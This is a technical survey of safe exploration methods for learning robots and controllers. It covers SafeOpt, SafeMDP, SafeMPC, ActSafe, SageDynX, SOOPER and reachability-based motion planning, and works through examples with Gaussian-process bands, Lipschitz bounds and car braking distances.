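To expand the region it knows to be safe, an agent needs to predict how safe a new point is before trying it. Let f(x) measure how safe point x is. For example, x could be a controller setting, and f(x) the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial with that setting. A point is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. The agent doesn't know f, but it can measure f(x), usually with some noise, at the points it tries.

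A Gaussian process turns these measurements into a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every x. It relies on a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the values at two points are related. A common choice is k = exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), where the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the relationship fades. Suppose that, before any data, the prediction is 0 everywhere with a standard deviation of 1. After one noise-free measurement y at x₁, the formulas are

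μ(x) = k(x, x₁)·y and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)².

With ℓ = 2 m and a measured value of 1.2, the prediction one metre away is 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.47. Four metres away it is 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the measurement provides almost no information there. A confidence band covers the values within a set number of standard deviations of the prediction. With two standard deviations on each side, the band one metre away runs from 0.12 to 2.00.

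Lipschitz continuity is a cruder assumption, that f changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′). If f is at least l at one point, it must be at least l − L·d at any point a distance d away. Every point within (l − h)/L of the first is therefore guaranteed to be safe.

### SafeOpt, one round at a time

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combines the two assumptions. It looks for the best setting in a finite list while trying only safe ones. The bands give a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the value of each setting. Each round has five steps:

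1. **Update the bands** with all the data so far, keeping whichever bound is tighter, the old or the new.
2. **Enlarge the certified set.** A setting x′ joins if some certified x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. **Find possible expanders**, the certified settings x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some uncertified x′. If the value at x turned out to be as high as the data allow, it would certify something new.
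4. **Find possible optima**, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
5. **Measure** the expander or possible optimum with the widest band.

Step 2 is pessimistic because an error there could cause a crash. Steps 3 and 4 can be optimistic because they are limited to settings already certified as safe, so a wrong guess would only waste a measurement.

Suppose that safety must not fall below 0, that it changes by at most 0.5 per metre, and that the agent can measure it at points one metre apart along a line. At the start, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.6. The lower bound guarantees safety out to 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 m, which includes the points at 1 m and 2 m. The band at 2 m is the widest, running from 0.2 to 1.8. If the value there were 1.8, everything out to 2 + 1.8/0.5 = 5.6 m would be safe, so this point is a possible expander and the agent measures it.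 The measurement raises the lower bound there to 0.6. The safe region now extends 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 m past this point, to 3.2 m, so the agent may try the point at 3 m.

The expanders matter even when the goal is to find the best setting. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a rule that always measures the most promising certified setting. That rule sometimes ignored low-scoring settings near the boundary and got stuck at a local optimum, because those settings had to be measured before better ones could be reached. On movie ratings and on recorded responses to spinal stimulation in rats, both methods very rarely chose an unsafe option, whereas a method with no safety rule quickly chose one. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) instead presents a method that first expands the safe region and then optimises inside it.

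*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to flight controllers. The starting region was a controller setting that the engineers already knew to be safe.

### An agent that has to travel

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, wherever it was before. A rover has to drive to the next place, and it could get stuck on the way. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the method to this problem. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the region that the agent may visit only if the state is

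- safe, according to the same lower bound and Lipschitz rule;
- reachable, in one action from a state already in the region;
- returnable, meaning that a path through certified safe states leads back to the region.

Suppose the point at 3 m in the example lies at the foot of a ledge that the robot can descend but not climb. The point is safe and reachable, but the robot must stay away until it has certified a way back, such as a ramp round the side. It must certify the states on the ramp as safe before it descends, but it doesn't need to have visited them.

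SafeMDP then selects the possible expander with the widest band, and the agent takes the shortest certified path there and makes a measurement. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, if the bands are correct, a path through safe states always connects any two states in the region. The agent can therefore keep moving among safe states forever, as in a controlled-invariant safe set, but it finds this region from data, starting from a small part of it.

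This is easier than Moldovan and Abbeel's problem because SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. Only the safety of each state is uncertain, so checking for a return path is an ordinary search through a map. When the robot's dynamics are unknown, the return path is uncertain too. Motion planners that keep a route home while entering unseen space must solve a similar problem.

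Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 m area of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety limit at 25° to leave a margin. Because the danger was in climbing, the same slope could be safe to descend but unsafe to climb. They ran every method for 525 measurements or until its first unsafe action.

Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it crossed the rim of a crater and eventually tried an unsafe move. With both conditions but no preference for expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The full algorithm stayed safe and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area.

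In the experiment, however, Turchetta and colleagues used a much narrower band than the proof requires. They certified states directly from this band instead of using the Lipschitz rule, and they tuned the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration. The result supports the three conditions but does not test the theorem.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

SafeOpt's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measurement is safe and the algorithm finds, after a finite number of measurements, a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. SafeMDP's theorem gives the same probability of safety and guarantees that the agent will eventually certify every safely reachable state, up to the tolerance ε. A state or setting is "safely reachable" if an agent could certify it by learning f to within ε everywhere it may go, enlarging the region, and repeating until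 the region stops growing. Halving ε raises the proven upper bound on the number of measurements at least fourfold.

Both theorems assume a safe seed, since the agent tries its first settings without checking them. One safe setting is enough for SafeOpt, and SafeMDP can start from one safe state with an action that leads back to that state.

They also need a correct smoothness constant. If safety in the example can fall by 0.8 per metre instead of 0.5, a value of 1.2 could drop to zero after 1.5 m, and the point at 2 m might be unsafe even though the algorithm certified it. A cautious engineer might choose 1.5 per metre, but then the algorithm can certify only points within 0.8 m of the first measurement. The next point is farther away than that, so exploration never begins.

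The third requirement is a kernel that suits the function. In the Gaussian process example, changing the length-scale from 2 m to 4 m raises the lower edge of the band from 0.12 to 0.67 at a point one metre from the measurement, with no new data. A single measurement isn't enough to determine which length-scale is right.

More exactly, f must belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that the kernel can build, and its norm in that space must be below a known limit. The norm is large for functions that take large values or change sharply over distances that are short compared with the kernel's length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 2 m, the smallest norm for a function that equals 1 at two points a metre apart is about 1.03, but it rises to about 4.1 if the function must equal 1 at one point and −1 at the other.

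The norm enters the theory through the width of the band, which extends √β standard deviations on each side, where

β = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ).

Here B is a limit on the squared norm, t is the number of measurements, and γ measures how much information t measurements could give about f. Even with B = γ = 1, ten measurements and δ = 0.05, √β is about 211. A band extending more than 200 standard deviations on each side would certify very little, so practitioners have had a strong incentive to use a narrower one.

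### Safe regions that stay out of reach

Suppose the line in the example is safe out to 4 m, unsafe from 4 to 6 m, and safe again beyond that. SafeOpt will never certify the far side, however many measurements it takes. Since f is below 0 at the nearest unsafe point and can't change faster than L per meter, its value at any safe point must be less than L times the distance between the two. The radius that SafeOpt can certify around a safe point therefore always ends before the unsafe stretch begins.

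A lack of information holds SafeOpt back. It doesn't travel between settings, so it could jump straight to 7 m if it had any reason to believe that 7 m was safe. In two dimensions, the agent may find a way round the unsafe area, but not if that area completely surrounds the safe region. When an engineer tunes a controller, the best settings may lie in a separate safe region across an unsafe area. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best setting in the reachable region. A second seed on the far side solves the problem for SafeOpt, but SafeMDP can't use one because it requires a safe path between any two seed states.

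A narrow safety margin can also keep the agent out of a safe area. With points one metre apart and L = 0.5, each new point needs a neighbour with a lower bound of at least 0.5. If safety is 0.4 all along a corridor, the corridor is safe but the agent can't enter it. Placing points half a metre apart would solve this, since the neighbour's lower bound would only have to be 0.25. However, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of controller parameters.

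### When the smoothness bound is wrong

The theory's wide bands and its norm limit have caused serious problems in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the theoretical band with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations on each side. This voids the guarantee, and in their experiments the true function could go far outside such bands even in fairly benign settings. A newer formula gives valid bands only slightly wider than the usual rules of thumb. It still needs a limit on the norm, and setting that limit too low led to significant safety violations.

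Nobody has a general way to find a valid limit. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem "largely unsolved", and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), which allows many more kinds of measurement noise, still assumes that the norm is known. Measurements can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound. In the example above, values of 1 and −1 a metre apart prove that the norm is at least 4.1, but no finite set of measurements can rule out a sharp dip between the measured points, which would make the norm much larger.

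Fiedler and colleagues propose leaving the norm out of the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the measurement noise. If a measurement gives y, the true value there is at least y − E, and L limits how quickly it can fall with distance. With E = 0.1 and L = 0.5, a reading of 1.3 means a true value of at least 1.2, which certifies the same 2.4 m as before. The Gaussian process only helps to choose where to measure next, so a poor kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The safety guarantee holds even in the worst case, provided L and E are right. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) has since applied the approach to a safety-critical control problem in vehicles.

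Researchers disagree about whether engineers know L any better than they know the norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can often get L from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider L about as hard to estimate as the norm. They give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a factor *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if *a* = 0.9999 but grows to about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001. A Lipschitz constant that covers both settings would be so large that the agent could hardly explore. A useful limit is much easier to find for a physical quantity such as the slope of a road.

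Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and uses a value near the largest of their norms as the limit. It also estimates separate limits for small areas around the measurements, because a function is often much smoother there than near the point of failure. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. On a function whose true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe measurements when given a limit of 1, and with a limit of 25 it was too conservative to find the optimum in the available time. The new algorithm found the optimum without making unsafe measurements. It also tuned the controller of a real inverted pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

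In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. With the settings in these experiments, the theorem states with 99% confidence that the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that the true function comes from, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about f.

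A follow-up, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), makes that belief explicit and drops the norm. The user chooses a distribution of possible functions, which may include sudden jumps. The algorithm draws many functions that fit the data, and the band runs from the lowest to the highest of them at each point. The algorithm again tuned a real pendulum without a safety violation, but its guarantee depends on how well the chosen distribution describes the true function.

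Members of both groups also worked together on *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026), which estimates the norm by measuring a function on finer and finer grids. At each stage, the method computes the smallest norm that fits the data. This value rises towards the true norm, and for certain kernels the theory predicts how it rises, so the method can estimate the limit. The Gaussian kernel in the examples above is not one of these kernels. The method also needs noise-free measurements from all over the domain, taken without risk. An engineer who wants a fast approximation of an existing controller can get them by computing the controller's output for any input, but a robot that doesn't yet know which places are dangerous can't.

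## Exploring when the robot's own dynamics are unknown

SafeMDP assumed that the agent knew where each action led and had to learn only which places were safe. Many robots instead have a good map of the obstacles but can't predict exactly how an action will move them, and every safety check depends on that prediction.

Suppose the car's designer knows only that full braking gives between 3 and 7 m/s². A car that brakes at rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so from 10 m/s it needs between 7.1 and 16.7 m. To be safe, it must start braking at least 16.7 m from the wall. If the designer assumed the middle value, 5 m/s², the car would start braking 10 m from the wall, and if the brakes really gave 3 m/s², it would hit the wall at 6.3 m/s.

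The car can leave less room for stopping if it first tests its brakes. At 10 m/s and well away from the wall, it brakes fully for half a second, and its speedometer shows a loss of 2.5 m/s, give or take 0.25 m/s. The braking rate must therefore lie between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², so the car needs at most 11.1 m to stop from 10 m/s. Although the brakes haven't changed, the car can now use 5.6 m of road that it previously had to avoid.

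### A set of models instead of one

Let f(s, a) be the next state after action a in state s, leaving out random disturbances. A Gaussian process can learn f from observed transitions, giving a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. After n updates, the set of plausible dynamics is

Fₙ = {f : |f(s, a) − μₖ(s, a)| ≤ βₖσₖ(s, a) for all s and a, and all k ≤ n},

where βₖ sets the width of the band. If the state has several components, such as distance and speed, the condition applies to each of them. A model has to fit inside every band so far, which means that the set can shrink but never grow. The bands are called calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics belong to all of these sets.

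The agent then follows a two-sided rule:

- **Pessimism:** execute a policy only if it is safe under every model in the set.
- **Optimism:** among those policies, prefer one that would reach an informative state under at least one model in the set.

SafeOpt divides the work in the same way, but when the dynamics are unknown, the uncertainty builds up over time. After one second of full braking from 10 m/s, the untested car could be moving at 3 to 7 m/s and have covered 6.5 to 8.5 m. A planner has to predict the next step from this whole range of states.

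### From stable regions to safe plans

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, based safety on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a value that falls at every step under a given controller, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. The states below a certain value form an invariant region, which the system cannot leave because its value can only fall. When the dynamics are uncertain, the value has to fall under every plausible model, so the region can grow as data rule out some of those models. The method was hard to use on a real robot because, as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes, it relied on resetting the system by hand at every time step and on dividing the state space into a grid.

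Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, checked individual plans instead. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, executes the first step and then plans again. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, starts with a rough physical model and learns its error with a Gaussian process. It encloses all the states that the robot might reach at each step in an ellipsoid:

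1. Approximate the physical model by a linear one, which turns the current ellipsoid into another ellipsoid.
2. Shift the result by the predicted model error and widen it by the error band.
3. Widen it again to cover the linear approximation and any change in the model error across the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose everything in a single ellipsoid, from which the next prediction starts.

Every ellipsoid has to stay within the safety limits, and the last has to lie inside a region where a backup controller is known to keep the robot safe. For a car on a motorway, the backup could be a simple controller that holds the car near the middle of the lane at low speed.

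If the planner can't find a new plan at the next step, the robot continues with the old one and then switches to the backup controller, so it always has a safe plan, however often the planner fails. Koller and colleagues prove by induction that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never breaks its limits.

Koller and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it once it had tilted too far. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction, and the algorithm began with 25 measurements from inside the safe region. One-step plans couldn't take the pendulum far from that region, so the algorithm soon stopped learning much. Five-step plans were too cautious at first, because the ellipsoids bounding the predicted states had grown too large by the end of the plan. Four-step plans gave the most information overall. The right length depends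 on how accurate the model already is, and they suggest lengthening the plan as the model improves.

SafeMPC keeps the robot safe but doesn't guarantee that it will learn enough to do its task well. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proved both safety and sufficient learning for continuous states and actions, with a constraint on expected cost in place of hard limits. The algorithm starts from a set of policies known to meet the cost budget and evaluates each new policy by its expected cost under the worst plausible model. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and chooses the safe policy that should visit the states where its model is most uncertain. It then starts to maximise reward.

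With high probability, every episode's policy meets the budget, and the final policy is close to the best that the agent could safely reach. But the proven bound on the number of exploratory episodes is very loose. It grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

On a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average model incurred some, though it ended with a higher reward. As and colleagues also trained ActSafe on camera images in Safety Gym, using an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. It violated the constraints far less than the methods they compared it with, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 full-length episodes) in which safety did not count. The warm-up made up less than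 5% of the data, but an untrained robot could do a lot of damage in that time.

### Learning without being put back at the start

ActSafe also needs a reset after every episode, which is often impractical for a drone in the air or a car on a track. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. The robot learns during one continuous run and must keep its states and actions within hard limits at every step. The method assumes that these limits and a bound on the random disturbances are known.

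The method compares three sets of policies. A policy is in the pessimistic set if it keeps the robot within its limits and ends in a known safe region under every plausible model and every allowed disturbance. It is in the optimistic set if at least one plausible model makes it safe with a margin ε. The truly safe policies lie between the two, apart from that margin. For the car, consider policies of the form "drive at 10 m/s and start full braking x metres from the wall", and suppose that the brakes really give 5 m/s². Ignoring ε, these values of x belong to each set:

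| Set of policies | Braking between 3 and 7 m/s² | Braking between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 16.7 m or more | 11.1 m or more |
| Truly safe | 10 m or more | 10 m or more |
| Optimistic | 7.1 m or more | 9.1 m or more |

Exploration is complete when the pessimistic set covers every policy that is truly safe with margin ε. This criterion excludes safe policies that the robot could discover only by trying unsafe ones, as with SafeOpt's disconnected safe regions.

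To explore, the robot looks for a pessimistically safe plan that, under at least one plausible model, would take it to a state with high uncertainty. The true dynamics may take it somewhere else, but Prajapat and colleagues prove that the robot learns something whether or not it reaches that state.

Suppose the robot aims for a point where the width of the error band is at least ε_d. If the band were narrower than a smaller threshold ε_c all along its actual path, it could miss by at most some distance D. A larger miss therefore means that it passed through at least one point where the band was wider than ε_c, and the measurement there is informative. After a smaller miss, the robot is within D of its target. If the width of the band changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, it is still at least ε_d − L_w·D where the robot ends up. Choosing

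ε_d = ε_c + L_w·D

makes this at least ε_c too, so every exploratory plan produces a useful measurement.

D can be large because errors accumulate over the plan. If f can magnify the difference between two states by a factor of L at each step, an error of ε_c per step can grow to ε_c(1 + L + L² + …). With ε_c = 0.01, no disturbances and 31 steps, the sum is 0.31 for L = 1 but about 1.8 for L = 1.1. Disturbances add to D in the same way, so a noisy system can't reach an arbitrarily small tolerance ε.

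By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot stays within its limits at all times and finishes exploring after finitely many model updates. For a given kernel, the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε_c², so halving the threshold requires about four times as many, or somewhat more. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same 1/ε² scaling for any algorithm with a comparable performance guarantee, so a better way of choosing where to explore can't avoid this growth in the worst case.

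Learning all of the dynamics would still waste time if the task depends on only part of them. A racing car, for example, doesn't need to know how it handles in a tight turn that no fast lap includes. Prajapat and colleagues therefore developed SageDynX, which compares the highest reward that any optimistic policy could earn under any plausible model with a reward that the best pessimistic policy is guaranteed to earn. If the two are close enough, more exploration can't improve the result much, so the robot stops exploring. Otherwise it executes a safe plan that passes through an informative state, preferably one relevant to the task, and plans again from wherever it is. It always has a plan for returning to the safe region but rarely has to use it.

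In simulation, SageDynX raced a car around an elliptical track and flew a drone along a heart-shaped path in wind. Prajapat and colleagues added up how far each vehicle strayed during the run from the path that a controller with perfect knowledge would have taken. They compared SageDynX with a controller that never learned and with one that explored before starting the task, for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the others' in both tasks, and they observed no violations. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half of its 60-millisecond time step.

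In the experiments, the planner checked each plan against 15 models drawn at random from the plausible ones. These can't cover the whole set, so the guarantee requires a safety margin that depends on the number of samples. Prajapat and colleagues omitted this margin and instead chose a number of samples that seemed to cover the reachable states well. They also gave the learner a short list of mathematical terms, nine for the car and 21 for the drone, so it had to find only their weights, which is much easier than learning an arbitrary function. The result is good evidence for learning during the task instead of before it, but weaker evidence that the vehicles would stay safe with a model that is harder to learn.

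### A cautious policy that can take over

Computing every state that a robot might reach becomes impractical when the robot is a humanoid or sees the world through a camera. SOOPER, the algorithm introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead relies on an existing policy that is safe but not very good at the task. This prior policy might come from a simulator or from recorded data. The robot follows a new policy as long as it could still switch to the prior and stay safe, and it switches before that is no longer possible.

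Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost that has already occurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the prior. If

cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) ≥ d,

where Q is the pessimistic estimate and d is the budget, the prior takes over for the rest of the episode. With a budget of 1.0, a cost so far of 0.6 and a discounted future cost of 0.5, the total is 1.1 and the prior takes over.

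Q includes a penalty for uncertainty. At each predicted step, SOOPER adds λσ to the expected cost, where σ is the model's uncertainty and λ is a constant large enough to cover the worst plausible model, so SOOPER doesn't have to search for that model. Suppose 0.25 of the 0.5 above is expected cost and the other 0.25 is the penalty. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 0.05, the total is 0.9 and the new policy can continue. The robot can then do things the prior would never have tried, with the same budget.

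SOOPER trains the new policy in simulated episodes generated by its learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can earn more on its own. This training problem has no separate cost constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier. In experiments without these early endings, the agent got no signal that it was triggering the prior, and it failed to reach the best safe performance.

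The training reward also includes a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so SOOPER explores while it learns the task, whereas ActSafe first explores without regard to reward. This gives SOOPER a stronger guarantee about performance during learning. If the information the model can gain grows slowly enough, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero.

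### What SOOPER promises

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy used in every episode has an expected discounted cost within the budget. A budget on expected cost does not rule out collisions, and the 1 − δ refers only to the model being right about the dynamics. If its model set contains the true dynamics and its other assumptions hold, SageDynX instead guarantees that the robot never leaves its limits.

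Discounting further weakens the theorem's guarantee. With γ = 0.99, on a robot that acts 60 times a second, a collision after five seconds (step 300) counts for only about 5% of its full cost. The experiments used undiscounted costs, so their results are more relevant to actual damage than the theorem is.

The main comparison covered five simulated tasks, including Safety Gym navigation, walking and car racing. All methods started from the same prior, which came from a simulator with slightly different physics, such as a pole of the wrong length or weaker motors. The baselines were SAILR, which also hands over to a backup policy, and two standard constrained methods with no guarantee during learning, CRPO and a primal-dual method. Only SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of any baseline that also stayed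 within budget. SOOPER also met the budget when balancing a pole from camera images, and when starting from a prior trained on 2 million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task.

These results concern average cost. Each measurement normally averaged 128 runs, so a few bad crashes could have gone unnoticed among many clean runs.

The hardware trial used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the controls and in the motion-capture system made the car's behaviour hard to predict. Starting from a prior trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward, and the average cost over five repetitions stayed within budget throughout. In a second trial, the prior came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget.

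The cost in the racing task was the car's kinetic energy whenever it touched a tyre, plus a fixed amount for leaving the permitted area. Contact at 2 m/s therefore incurred a quarter of the cost of contact at 4 m/s. This is a sensible measure of damage to a toy car, and a policy that occasionally brushes against a tyre can still stay within the budget.

### Are the error bands right?

All of these guarantees depend on the true dynamics being in the plausible set. If the car tested its brakes only on a dry road, planning for the worst case in the set won't protect it on ice, because the set contains no model of an icy road.

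For Gaussian processes, the theory requires a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, which is as much a problem here as for SafeOpt. In their experiment, Koller and colleagues also used two standard deviations instead of the interval width the theory prescribes.

The methods that can handle images or complicated robots replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. No norm limit applies to such an ensemble. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and the estimated uncertainty is then low even though the prediction is wrong. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that the estimates were reliable in its experiments, but this does not show that they would be reliable on other tasks.

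The theoretical value of SOOPER's penalty shows why practical versions depart from the proofs. It is

λ = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √m)·β/σ_noise,

where m is the number of state variables, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the random disturbances, and C is a constant at least as large as the highest cost of a single step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.0001 at every step would then add about 59 to the predicted cost, more than twice the budget of 25 common in Safety Gym. The prior would take over almost immediately and the agent would learn very little.

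A smaller λ allows more exploration. In experiments on the pole-balancing task, larger values kept the cost within budget more consistently, while smaller ones gave higher reward. Trying several values is an easy way to find a good compromise in a simulator, but on a real robot, discovering that a value is too small means exceeding the budget.

### Someone has to supply the first safe behaviour

All of these methods need a safe region or initial policies to start from. SafeMPC needs a safe region and a controller that keeps the robot inside it, which Koller and colleagues admit is difficult to find for general systems. SageDynX needs a similar region and assumes that the robot can travel between any two points in it. To guarantee near-optimal reward, it also assumes that the robot already has an accurate model of the dynamics inside the region. ActSafe and SOOPER start from policies, which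 are easier to obtain for a complicated robot but harder to verify.

SOOPER's prior policy must meet the budget under every model in the initial set. A designer can train it in a simulator with a large penalty for uncertainty, but then needs a trustworthy bound on the difference between the simulator and the real robot. The theory also assumes that the prior's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's from any state, including states the prior would never reach by itself. A policy trained to drive slowly around tyres may act poorly when it takes over at high speed next to one.

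The experiments suggest that the prior doesn't have to be especially good at the task. SOOPER reached similar performance from three priors that differed in how cautious they were. It also stayed within budget when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed actions that ranged from −1 to 1, even though the priors had trained without such errors. But all of these priors were cautious enough to meet the budget at the start, so the tests don't show how much harm a prior that exceeded it would do before the learner could correct it.

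## How guaranteed-safe motion planning works

The learners in the previous section had to be given a safe region or a safe policy before they could start. A guaranteed-safe motion planner computes its own safe behaviour from a model of the robot, several times a second. It can do this because its designer has already bounded the model's error.

### One planning cycle

A detailed model predicts a robot's motion well but is usually too slow to plan with. A simple model is fast, but the robot can't follow its plans exactly. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design*, use both. Their method, Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD), does the slow work before the robot moves:

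- **Planning model.** The designer chooses a family of trajectories that depend on a few numbers, called parameters. For the car, the family could be "drive at speed k for half a second, then brake to a stop".
- **Tracking error.** The detailed model shows how far the real robot can stray from any of these trajectories.
- **Reachable set.** The trajectories and the error together give, for each plan, every position that any part of the robot could occupy while following it.

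Once the robot is moving, it carries out the beginning of one plan while it looks for the next:

1. Detect obstacles, and predict where the robot will be when the next plan would begin.
2. Discard every plan whose reachable set touches an obstacle.
3. Choose the remaining plan that gets closest to the goal.
4. Switch to it when the planning time runs out. If there is no new plan, continue with the old one, which ends in a fallback.

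The car's fallback is to brake to a stop. *Technical Report* (2019) applies RTD to quadrotors. The drone's fallback is to stop and hover, and it can then land vertically.

Suppose that the car has 0.5 s to find each new plan, brakes at 5 m/s² and strays at most 0.3 m from its plan. A stationary obstacle is 18 m ahead. Each plan needs room for the half-second of driving, for the braking and for the error:

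| Speed | Driving for 0.5 s | Braking | Error | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 0.3 m | 15.3 m | Accepted |
| 11 m/s | 5.5 m | 12.1 m | 0.3 m | 17.9 m | Accepted |
| 12 m/s | 6 m | 14.4 m | 0.3 m | 20.7 m | Rejected |

Suppose the car follows the 10 m/s plan. Half a second later the obstacle is 13 m away, and another half-second at 10 m/s would again need 15.3 m, so the planner rejects that plan. If the family also includes plans that start with gentle braking, the car can slow down at 3 m/s² for the next half-second. It covers 4.6 m in that time and slows to 8.5 m/s, from which it can stop in another 7.2 m. With the error, the total is about 12.2 m, so the plan passes. If the planner doesn't find this plan in time, the car brakes fully, as its old plan requires, and stops at least 2.7 m short of the obstacle.

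### Why there is always a safe plan

This procedure keeps the robot safe no matter how often the planner fails. The proof shows that the robot starts every cycle with a plan that can bring it from its current state to a standstill, and that the plan's reachable set touches no obstacle.

The robot begins at rest and clear of obstacles, so its first plan can be to stay where it is. Suppose that it has a safe plan at the start of some cycle. It follows the first part of that plan during the cycle, so it doesn't collide. If the planner finds a new plan in the meantime, the robot has a verified plan for the next cycle. If not, the rest of the old plan leads to a standstill through positions that the planner has already checked. A robot that has already stopped can stay put. In every case the robot has a safe plan for the next cycle, so by induction it always has one and never collides.

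This property is recursive feasibility, which Kousik and colleagues call persistent feasibility. The argument for SafeMPC, described in the previous section, is the same, except that a learned model replaces the known error bound and a backup controller replaces the stop.

By the same argument, the states from which the robot has a verified plan form a controlled invariant set, meaning one that the robot can always stay inside. If braking immediately counts as a plan, the car's set is d ≥ v²/10 + 0.3, which is the set of recoverable states with an extra 0.3 m for the tracking error. The planner doesn't have to compute the whole set, only find one plan that starts from the robot's next state.

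### Forward and backward reachable sets

The reachable sets in the planning cycle are forward reachable sets, which contain every state the system can reach from a given start. For example, if a car's brakes slow it by between 4 and 5 m/s², then after one second of full braking from 10 m/s it will have travelled 7.5 to 8 m and will be moving at 5 to 6 m/s.

A backward reachable set instead contains every state from which the system can end up in some target. If the target is the failure set and the robot does its best to avoid it, the backward set contains the states from which the worst disturbance can still force a failure. For the same car, these are the states with d < v²/8. Without disturbance, the backward set would consist of the failure set and the inevitable collision states.

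*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a reachable set, which concerns one exact moment, from a reachable tube, which covers a whole period. Collision checks need the tube because a set for one moment can miss a crash that happens earlier. If the model doesn't include the effects of a crash, a car can drive through a lamp post and be clear of it a second later.

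A planner can use either forward or backward sets. With forward sets, it checks each plan against the obstacles it sees. A designer can use backward sets to compute in advance which states to avoid and the best action in each state, but must either already know the obstacles or find a formulation that doesn't depend on them.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes backward sets by treating safety as a game between the robot and the disturbance. Let g(s) be the distance from state s to the failure set, negative inside it. The robot tries to keep its smallest future distance as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. The value function is the result when both play perfectly:

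V(s) = max over the robot's actions, min over disturbances, of the smallest g(sₜ) at any future time t.

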